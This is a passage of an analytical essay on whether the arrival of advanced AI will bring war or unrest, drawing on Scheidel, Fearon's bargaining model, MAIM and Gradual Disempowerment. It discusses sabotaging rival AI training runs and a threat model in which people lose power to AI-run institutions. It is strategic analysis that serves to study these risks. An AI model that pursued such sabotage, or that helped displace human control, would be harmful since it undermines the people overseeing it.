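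His evidence covers thousands of years. The Black Death of the 14th century killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and the surviving workers could demand higher wages because labor was scarce. During the Second World War, governments taxed the rich heavily and took control of much of the economy. He told Stanford that the war "uniformly hugely reduced inequality" in the countries that fought it. In Japan, the richest 1 percent's share of national income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945.

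For revolutions, Scheidel uses the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. RANE's *The Price We Pay for Better Living* (2017) gives his figures. Russia's index was about 0.36 in 1904 and 0.27 to 0.28 between 1968 and 1991. China's fell from roughly 0.4 in the 1930s to 0.31 when Mao Zedong died in 1976, and to 0.23 in 1984. Nearly half of China's fall came after Mao's death, in peacetime and under a government that was restoring markets. Scheidel could reply that the revolution had already destroyed the landlords, so peasants shared widely in the later growth.

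Iacono, in *Book Review*, hopes that Scheidel's book will lead other scholars to study peaceful ways of reducing inequality. Britain may have reduced inequality peacefully in the late 19th century. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that its Gini index fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, as voters gained influence and more workers acquired skills. That fall is larger than Scheidel's figures for either communist revolution, but Acemoglu and Robinson warn that 19th-century income data are not very reliable.

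In *Wealth and History* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström challenges the thesis as it applies to wealth. He finds that elites once owned most private wealth in Western countries, and that ordinary households now own most of it, largely as homes and pension savings. He argues that wealth became more equal mainly because many people acquired some, and much less because wars destroyed the fortunes of the rich. His findings make a peaceful route to equality more plausible, but households bought those homes out of earnings. If machines drove wages down, people would need another way to acquire property.

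South Korea and Taiwan are harder to classify. Acemoglu and Robinson report that South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under a 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Neither had a communist revolution, but both governments had seen one succeed in mainland China and feared the same at home. Scheidel can fairly say that violence made these reforms possible. Yet the landowners lost their land by law rather than to a revolutionary army, which is the kind of difference that "avoidable cost" is meant to describe.

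Even if Scheidel is entirely right, his thesis covers only inequality, which is one part of the cost of a transition. He doesn't claim that inequality must end in violence. He thinks the violent shocks of the past have become less likely, which he welcomes, but concludes that inequality will probably last. A society could remain very unequal while nearly everyone in it lived longer and grew richer. His evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a transition will be both peaceful and fair than to expect a violent one.

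### The nuclear transition

Nuclear weapons suddenly and enormously increased governments' destructive power. The only two used in war killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. Since then, the major nuclear powers have not fought a full-scale war with each other. They came close in Korea, where Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Millions of people died in that war and in others where the two sides backed opposing armies.

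The first attempt to avoid a nuclear arms race failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would send inspectors everywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, and inspections arranged later.

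Each proposal required one side to trust the other when it was most exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own work and admitted foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building any. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, which led to a bomb test in 1949, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted real inspection on any terms. If so, the arms race was unavoidable by the standard of what people could agree on given their suspicions.

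For a few years, the United States had a weapon that its rival would soon have too, which is the position in which de Garis expects the Terrans to strike first. John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, reportedly favoured an early attack. In 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech that the country start a war to compel peace, and President Truman's administration disowned the speech. Truman's advisers considered preventive war in a major policy review that year and recommended against it. President Eisenhower raised the idea privately in 1953, but his government formally rejected it the next year.

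American leaders refused partly for moral reasons, since many thought a surprise attack would make their country no better than Japan at Pearl Harbor. They also doubted it would work. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The decision shows that a government can hold back even when it sees its lead disappearing, but not that it would do so if it expected to win quickly with few losses.

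Several accidents could have undone this restraint. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

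People often cite these incidents as proof that the world was lucky. They can also be read as evidence that the precautions worked, since a last switch held in North Carolina, and Petrov's superiors might have doubted the alarm even if he had believed it. The record of peace can't settle which reading is closer to the truth. If the chance of nuclear war had been the same, $p$, in every year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be

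$$(1-p)^{77}$$

If the annual risk of nuclear war were 5 percent, the chance of going 77 years without one would be about 2 percent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. The chance rises to 21 percent with an annual risk of 2 percent, and to 46 percent with a risk of 1 percent. Neither of these lower risks can be ruled out, though even a 1 percent annual risk adds up to a 63 percent chance of nuclear war over a century. The calculation may also be too reassuring, because people can look back on 77 years without nuclear war only in a world where enough of them survived. If a war in 1962 or 1983 had killed nearly everyone, few people would be left to count it as evidence that the risk was high.

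## Will states fight over who gets there first?

A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would have to choose between striking first and waiting, as American leaders did early in the nuclear age, but it might have months to decide instead of years. Whether it would attack depends partly on why governments go to war when both sides could usually do better by negotiating.

### Why bargaining fails

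War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If both know roughly how a war would end, they can agree on a similar division without fighting, and each can keep part of what the war would have destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon asked in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why governments so often fail to do this. His analysis is the basis of the bargaining model of war.

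Fearon gave two main reasons. Governments may disagree about who would win, and talking doesn't easily settle this, because each side has reason to exaggerate its strength and hide the weapons it would rely on. Or they may agree about who would win but not trust each other to keep a bargain. This is the same commitment problem that made a frightened elite's promises worthless in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the vote. Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but thought governments could usually offer something else in compensation.

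The commitment problem is most dangerous when one side is growing stronger. The rising state would like to avoid war by promising generous terms, but once it is strong it will have no reason to honour them. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight a preventive war while it still has a chance. Robert Powell worked out this logic in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls one of his analyses the canonical example of how a shift in power can cause war between governments that know everything about each other.

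### An example with two states

Suppose states A and B share an income of 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. All present and future income is then worth 10. Either state can start a war that settles the division for good. The winner takes all the income, and the war costs each side 0.5. If A wins with probability $p$, war is worth this much to B:

$$W(p) = \frac{1-p}{1-\delta} - c$$

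Here $\delta$, the weight on next year's income, is 0.9, and $c$, the cost of war, is 0.5. If the two states are equally strong, war is worth 4.5 to each, while splitting the income equally every year is worth 5. As long as their strength doesn't change, they have no reason to fight.

Now suppose that A is about to acquire a technology that will raise its chance of winning to $p'$ next year. The most A can offer B now is the whole of this year's income, which is 1. From next year, A will have no reason to give B more than B could get by fighting. B therefore attacks now if

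$$W(p) > 1 + \delta W(p')$$

If A's chance of winning jumps from 50 to 90 percent, B gets 4.5 from fighting now and only 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.45, from waiting. B therefore attacks, although neither side has misjudged anything and both would have preferred a lasting settlement. To prevent the attack, A would have to promise B about 39 percent of the income in every later year. But once A is strong, it can give B just 5 percent without B choosing to fight.

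If A's chance rises by the same total amount in eight yearly steps of 5 percentage points, B can at first get 4.5 by fighting at once or up to 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6, by waiting. B therefore waits, and does so at every later step. The smallest payments that keep the peace give B 90 percent of the income in the first year, 85 percent in the second and so on down to 55 percent in the eighth, then 5 percent a year after that. B ends up as weak as after the jump, but A has paid for each year's peace with income it already had, so B never had to rely on a distant promise.

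Substituting the formula for $W$ into the condition for attack and rearranging it gives the largest shift that peace can survive. B attacks if

$$p' - p > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\bigl(p + (1-\delta)c\bigr)$$

provided that war would still be worth something to B next year. Starting from equal strength, the limit is about 6 percentage points a year. The pace of the shift therefore matters more than its total size. Negotiating more often wouldn't raise the limit. If the two states bargained every week, A could offer only a week's income each time, and the limit would be about 0.11 percentage points a week, which is still about 6 a year.

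The cost of war matters too, though less smoothly. The table shows the limit for different costs to B, again starting from equal strength.

| Cost of war to B | Largest yearly rise in A's chance that keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 percentage points |
| 2 | 8 percentage points |
| 3 | 9 percentage points |
| 4 or more | Any rise |

Moderate war costs make little difference, because B would accept them to avoid decades of poverty. At a cost of 4, war is worth only 1 to B. A can match that by giving B its whole income for one year, even if B gets nothing afterwards, so no jump is large enough to provoke an attack. This result assumes that A can't leave B with less than nothing, which a government that fears conquest might not believe.

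The example also treats each state as a single person who cares only about income. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's reasons to an AI race and adds national pride, which could make leaders refuse to trade away sovereignty even when coordination requires it. Such a government might reject a payment that the formula predicts it will accept.

### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. He called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

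Critics have questioned both the choice of cases and the explanation. Joseph Nye, another political scientist, pointed out that Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in the 19th century and fought it only in 1914, and asked whether this was one case or two. German leaders also feared Russia's growing power, so the First World War was not simply a struggle between Britain and Germany. Allison's list leaves out some peaceful transitions, such as China's economy overtaking Japan's around 2010.

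The bargaining model fits some of the wars better than Allison's description does. In 1914 German generals expected that within a few years Russia would be too strong to defeat. In 1941 Japan had a far smaller economy than the United States and no prospect of overtaking it, and an American oil embargo and American rearmament would soon make Japan weaker still by comparison. In both cases a state that expected its relative power to decline attacked before that happened, although historians dispute how much this fear contributed to the German decision.

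Two of the 16 cases fall after 1945, and neither led to war, as we would expect if nuclear weapons had made war destructive enough to pass the point in the table where no shift provokes an attack. But one of these cases is the rise of Germany since 1990 among European allies that had other reasons to stay peaceful, so in effect only the Cold War supports this explanation. All 16 transitions also took years or decades, so we can't infer from them how governments would behave if the balance of power changed in months.

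### Preventive attack over AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AGI. They argue that the danger depends on what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This last factor includes the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

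Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, though their summary gives no probability. They find a preventive attack more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one with it than when a state wants to stop a rival from getting it first. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

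The worked example suggests why the leader is the more dangerous party. Suppose B has the monopoly and a 90 percent chance of winning a war. It already takes nearly all the income, so a rival that is catching up has almost nothing left to offer it. The largest shift compatible with peace drops from about 6 percentage points a year to less than 2. A state with the only AGI might also expect its attack to succeed with few losses, but it might be able to get what it wants by threats alone.

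According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep the lead. Even then, they would attack only if they thought they could stop the rival without starting a general war that would ruin them too. Few leaders are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which helps explain why the estimated risk is low.

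Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that people who advise governments on AI usually want leaders to take it more seriously, but leaders who do so may be more willing to attack. If advisers keep quiet, however, they lose the chance to prepare leaders for a crisis, and they can't stop rival leaders from reaching the same conclusion by themselves. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that Burdette and Demelash also suggest spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres, so that an attack would achieve less even if leaders take AI seriously.

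At present, Chinese leaders do not seem to expect a sudden defeat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, but they say China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies get to AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. If so, China would gain little by attacking and would be in no hurry to prevent a sudden American lead, even though it has the most to lose from one.

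That could change, and some forms of attack would require few resources. Mueller lists chip factories, power lines, the AI models themselves and the people who build them as possible targets, and missile strikes, assassination and sabotage too subtle for anyone to notice as possible methods. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Mueller warns that defences deter less well when an attack takes few resources, because the attacker loses little by trying even if it will probably fail. Threats of retaliation don't help much either if the victim can't tell who was responsible.

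### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a system in which the threat of such attacks would create stability. If any state bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project by secretly corrupting its training runs or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

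MAIM makes most sense if superintelligence would give its owner world domination, which Wildeford identifies as its first premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state that expects a rival to gain such power will try to stop it, so the realistic choice may be between sabotage and something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM this way in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and say that it needs stabilising measures to work. In the worked example, a reliable means of sabotage would let B prevent the jump in A's strength without going to war.

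Three RAND analysts responded within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker if the most advanced projects depend on a few huge sites. In that case, though, Burdette and Demelash's remedy of dispersing and hardening data centres would work against MAIM by making sabotage harder. It would make a limited attack less tempting, but it would also leave a frightened rival with fewer options short of war.

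Timing an attack on a rival's AI project is a more serious problem. Superintelligence would develop through many small improvements, and no obvious line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap between the two countries' capabilities. A government would have to judge this gap from outside, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's designers acknowledge. A government that waits for certainty might find that its rival already has an AI capable of stopping the attack, but acting sooner may start a war over a false alarm.

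Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear weapons is backwards. Mutual assured destruction discouraged a first strike because the victim could always strike back, whereas MAIM would keep the peace by constantly threatening a first strike. He expects both sides to watch each other with growing paranoia. But some sabotage could be much less dangerous than a nuclear strike. Corrupting a training run might set a company back months and kill nobody, and a government might choose to overlook it. The danger is that one side regards an attack as limited while the other treats it as the start of a war.

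As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level, and protect their power grids, computer networks and other vital systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend resilience instead of winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr's case depends largely on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with years between a discovery and its effects. If it does, the worked example supports him, but it also suggests that states are least likely to fight during a gradual shift anyway. A sudden shift would test his measures harder. He says they would act as shock absorbers, but a promise not to attack is least believable when the state that made it is about to be overtaken.

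### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one country conquer another that has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons existed, the stronger side in a conflict between major powers could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Now such a conflict is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but nobody can safely invade it. A country made vastly richer by AI would face the same difficulty.

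To escape this, a state would need to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one it launched. The first would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, hidden bombers and buried stores, and destroying them before any could fire. Fearon says this involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. Even if an attack needed only 100 independent steps, each 99 percent reliable, all of them would work just 37 percent of the time. The enemy could make the attack harder by using decoys or moving its submarines to inland lakes that foreign navies can't reach.

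Perfect defence would be at least as difficult. Missiles can change course at random, which an AI can't predict. A country that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon admits that his argument would fail if an AI could control people's minds, including generals' and leaders'. He objects to debates in which someone answers every countermeasure by giving AGI another power, because no policy can protect against an opponent with unlimited abilities. This is a fair rule for an argument, but superintelligence might have abilities that nobody has thought of. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Rodriguez interviewed, say that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, its owner could gain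 unrivalled power to threaten and dominate others.

Fearon's countermeasures also take time. A navy needs years to build new submarines, while an intelligence explosion might take months. But the attacker also has to build its weapons, and Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design requires factories, training and thousands of decisions. The defender's advantage therefore depends on whether hiding weapons remains quicker than learning to find them. Fearon makes a reasonable case that it will, but he can't test it.

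If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would make preventive war over AI much less likely between states that have them. They would make attacking a rival more dangerous and give the weaker state something to bargain with after the shift in power, so it would have less to fear from waiting. Countries without nuclear weapons would get neither benefit. Fearon compares AGI to the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and expects it might let an early user seize disputed land. But he guesses that better targeting will favour defenders on balance, because attackers have to expose themselves by moving.

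But governments may react to a threat that isn't real. LawAI warns in a commentary that countries in danger of losing their nuclear deterrent would take big risks to preserve it. Fearon expects that even a modest improvement in finding submarines could set off an arms race. In a severe crisis, either side might also fire first for fear that the other was about to, which he thinks is much more likely than a planned first strike.

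### The fear of being trampled

Some writers on AI think it could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get its way across every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt this, but they worry that other governments might believe it. If a government expected a rival to use such an advantage to threaten its country's survival, which they call "trampling", it might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

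This drops the assumption that B can't end up with less than nothing. Suppose the war would cost B 8, so that fighting now is worth −3 even with an equal chance of winning. B would rather accept poverty than fight. But if it valued being trampled at worse than about −4.4, it would attack, because waiting would be worth less than 1 − 0.9 × 4.4, or about −3. The high cost of war keeps the peace when only income is at stake, but it may not deter leaders who expect their country to disappear.

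Patell and Guest therefore want the United States to show that it would not trample its adversaries even if it could. They argue that this strategy, which they call restraint, would serve American interests by making an attack on the United States less likely. One method is to make breaking a promise more harmful to the United States, for example by making the promise in public. Another, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make trampling difficult or impossible. Some of their suggestions are practical now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that shape an AI system's behaviour, but others depend on technology that doesn't exist.

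Reassuring a rival is difficult for two reasons. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it no longer needed to, because money or reputation that seems a large sacrifice today might look trivial to a country with overwhelming power. Leaders also change, and the same leader may become more ambitious as power grows. Patell and Guest concede that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Their proposal would probably not reassure a rival that was certain of American advantage and hostility.

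But a rival is more likely to be uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Americans would use it so brutally. It may also expect to catch up later. In the original example, suppose B thinks that A's strength will either jump next year or not change at all. If war costs B 0.5, B attacks when it puts the chance of the jump above 15 percent. If war costs B 3, that threshold rises to 44 percent. So when war is already very costly, a promise of restraint may be enough even if it only partly convinces the rival.

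Private companies complicate such promises. In the United States they build the most advanced AI, and the government might not control how they use it. Yet Patell and Guest report that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers regarded the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore give less weight to a president's promise than to what American companies do.

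### Misjudging who is ahead

Governments could also go to war because they disagree about who is stronger and each expects to win. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that the tests used to measure them are often unreliable. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers.

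In the worked example, no settlement can satisfy both states if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 110 percent, as they would if each put its chance at 56 percent. If war cost each side 4 instead of 0.5, the estimates would have to add up to more than 180 percent to rule out a settlement. High costs therefore let states overestimate their chances by much more and still settle, provided that both governments recognise those costs.

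Sharing information would reduce the disagreement, but a rival that learned how a cyberweapon worked could fix the weakness the weapon exploited. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a Chinese plan to reach AGI within 12 months, participants wanted the American government to better understand AI progress at home and abroad. They knew about the Chinese plan from the start, but real leaders might have to guess what a rival was planning.

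In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger. She thinks governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long, ambiguous period before AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects a faster race to be more dangerous because speed pushes companies and governments to cut corners. The bargaining model partly supports both views. A shorter period of uncertainty gives governments fewer occasions to misjudge each other, but a faster shift in power makes a lasting bargain harder even if they judge correctly. Speed alone doesn't make a race more open, and a slow shift that both sides could observe would be safest.

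Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would also speed up the automation of weapons and leave people less time to decide in a crisis. Weaker nuclear powers might let machines order a launch, as the Soviet Union prepared to do in part with its "dead hand" system. AI advice might correct some human errors, but leaders under pressure could rely too heavily on systems that an enemy had manipulated.

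Several of these dangers are most likely to occur together in Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States might defend it, and Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. AI could make a war there deadlier. Fearon says that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, and that American bases there are already vulnerable to missiles. Mueller adds that each side might attack the other's AI industry, even if AI had nothing to do with the decision to fight.

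### Wars that begin elsewhere

Most research on AI and war concerns the United States and China. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether this focus neglects civil wars, wars between smaller countries and conflicts in which larger powers support opposing sides. They find little support for the common assumption that such conflicts contribute less than a tenth as much to the risk of global catastrophe as great-power war does. But they don't estimate the risk of a direct war between great powers, so they can't give the true ratio.

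Part of Kempkey and colleagues' case concerns terrorism. Armed groups learn in war zones how to use weapons under real conditions, which is hard to learn from a manual or a chatbot. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and reached 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that human skill is what has spread so far, and that more advanced AI might or might not follow. Fearon also expects terrorists with biological or chemical weapons to be a greater danger than AI-enabled conquest. Kempkey and colleagues are least sure that desperate armies will deploy AI systems they can't control.

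They are more confident that small wars could draw in great powers. There were 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan, where Russian and American naval forces operate near each other. AI could make such wars harder to contain by speeding up decisions, filling the news with convincing fakes and giving larger powers new weapons to test in them.

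Kempkey and colleagues call an effect "likely" when they are confident about its direction, and they warn that it may be small. They also assume that smaller states and armed groups will get access to capable AI. Their formula for escalation multiplies the number of such wars by the share with great powers on opposing sides, the chance that one of these escalates and the chance that attempts to calm it fail.

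Suppose there are 60 wars a year, great powers take opposing sides in a tenth of them, 5 percent of those start to escalate into a great-power war, and diplomacy fails to stop the escalation a tenth of the time. These invented numbers give a 3 percent chance of a great-power war each year. If AI left leaders so little time that diplomacy failed twice as often, the chance would rise to 6 percent, even if wars were no more frequent and neither great power had gained on the other.

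## Will the losers within countries revolt, be paid, or be suppressed?

Even if states stay at peace, AI could cause conflict within them. When some people's work loses its value, those who gain may compensate them, for example with a pension or a share of the profits. The losers may revolt through mass strikes, sabotage or an attempt to bring down the government. Or the government may suppress them with police, surveillance and laws against protest. Governments often combine compensation with suppression. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck gave workers sickness and accident insurance while enforcing a law that banned socialist meetings and newspapers.

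### What decides between them

A slow decline in jobs would let most people work until they retire, so they would have little reason to act together. A collapse within a few years would give millions of people the same grievance at once.

Who holds the gains also matters. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists distribution first among the grievances that could turn people against AI, and adds that the people building the technology have themselves predicted disruption. Unlike a farmer ruined by bad weather, someone ruined by AI can blame a particular company, and may have heard its chief executive forecast the loss. Concentrated gains are in one way easier to share, since a tax on a few companies could raise a great deal, but those companies can also spend heavily to prevent the tax.

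The outcome depends mainly on whether the government still needs the losers as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If it does, they can threaten to withhold their labor, taxes or military service, and paying them is usually wiser than fighting them. The order in which machines replace people therefore matters. Office workers who lose their jobs while the police and army are still human have much more bargaining power than they would after the government had automated its security forces.

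### Power that comes from being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people largely because neither can function without them. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. States need people to run offices, pay taxes and fight. That dependence gave rulers reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even dictators need people to staff the secret police.

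In rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, the government depends less on taxing its people. It can buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite, and it has less reason to listen to everyone else. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, its government could be in the same position.

Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed in three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Human soldiers are an unreliable check, though. In 1989 the Chinese army obeyed orders to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. But automated forces might never refuse, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it grew.

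People could lose power to AI without anyone planning it. Companies would replace workers to cut costs and ministries would replace officials to work faster, each fearing that rivals would do so first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while losing their influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen without a battle, and de Garis's Terrans would have no means to fight. Such a transition would look gentle if measured only by deaths, even while people were losing most of their rights.

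Jedlička objects that people would resist long before this point. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion, but they don't show that the companies would succeed. People might also keep bargaining power for longer than the argument suggests. If machines did 90 percent of all work but the economy still couldn't run without the people who did the rest, those people could stop it by striking, as train drivers can stop a city today. The argument is most convincing for an economy that needs almost no human work, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate when such an economy will arise or how likely it is.

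### The landowners' example

Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a warning against the hope that people could live as shareholders in an AI economy, much as aristocrats once lived on rents. In 1800 landowners held much of the country's wealth and dominated Parliament, so they seemed well placed to profit from industry. But most of the growth came from factories, railways and mines, and farming's share of British national income fell from about a third to less than a tenth over the century.

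Suppose land makes up half of a country's wealth. If total wealth grows tenfold while the value of land only doubles, the landowners' share falls from 50 to 10 percent, although they are twice as rich as before. Some landowners did invest in a new industry by buying railway shares. But investors can't easily buy into companies that don't exist yet, and the founders of successful ones often keep much of the gain. Owners also depend on managers who understand the business better than they do, and this gap in understanding would be far wider if the managers were AI systems.

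The decline of British landowners is more reassuring about violence. They lost their dominance without a revolution, and many remained very rich. Political power can also long outlast the economic power behind it. The House of Lords, where landowners were strongest, could block most laws until 1911, decades after industry had overtaken farming. But the industrialists who displaced them lived under the same laws, needed workers, and often wanted their children to marry into the old families. AI systems, or a few people who owned them, might have no such ties to everyone else.

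### Votes and cheap compensation

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people without jobs would still have votes. Pensioners do not work and would be weak in a violent revolt, yet democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them. But pensioners have the support of workers, who expect to grow old and want the payments to continue. That support would disappear if hardly anyone worked. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to matter less if politicians rely on AI to advise them and write their laws.

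Norway was a well-established democracy when it found a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. Many autocratic oil states were already autocratic before the oil money came. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But the Norwegian government still relies on its people's work and taxes, so its experience can't show what would happen to a government that needed neither.

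Another reply is that compensating workers would become cheap. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60. If output grew to 50,000, paying the former workers 100 a year would leave them much better off and use only 0.2 percent of output. Even selfish rulers might give up so little. This extends the abundance argument from rival states to social classes, and it gives strong reason to expect that rich societies could prevent poverty. The argument is weaker if land and energy become scarce, because their prices might rise as fast as output. In that case, a payment fixed as a share of output would protect people better than a fixed sum.

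### Why people might not believe the offer

Even when compensation could benefit everyone, the people it is meant for may not trust the offer. Suppose automation would raise output from 100 to 500, and the owners would receive all of it unless they made transfers. If they paid the former workers 100 a year, both groups would be better off than before. But the workers would have to let machines replace them first and rely on the payments afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson think elites solved this commitment problem in the past by extending the vote, but here automation would permanently weaken the people who receive the promise.

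If the group in power cares only about its own income, the most it will pay is what it would lose by not paying:

$$T = w + pL$$

Here $w$ is the output the group would lose if unpaid people stopped cooperating, $p$ is how much refusing to pay would raise the chance of a revolt, and $L$ is what a revolt would destroy. Once machines do all the work, $w$ is zero. If a revolt would destroy half of the 500 and refusing to pay made one 40 percentage points more likely, the group would pay up to 100. If automated police reduced that increase to 1 percentage point, the group would pay at most 2.5. The country would be just as rich, and the group could afford to pay 100 just as easily, but it would no longer have a selfish reason to pay that much.

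Workers who foresee this have reason to resist the machines while a strike can still do damage, even if nobody has lost income yet. Distrust alone could therefore cause a revolt that a believable promise would have prevented. A revolt would hurt both owners and workers, so the cost is avoidable if someone can find a way to make the promise binding.

Goodwill could fill the gap, but every new leader would have to share it. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that if the state pays people's entire income, it gains economic power over them. A government that can stop someone's payments may not need to send the police, so the same programme could be used both to compensate people and to suppress them.

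### Payments made in advance

Governments could try to avoid the problem by giving people a stake in AI companies before their work loses its value. For example, the national fund mentioned earlier would own shares and pay every citizen a dividend. Alaska has paid its residents yearly dividends from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the dividend, like other spending, requires the legislature's approval each year. The dividend has survived, and Alaskans can punish politicians who cut it, but a state that controls such a fund can still reduce or stop the payments.

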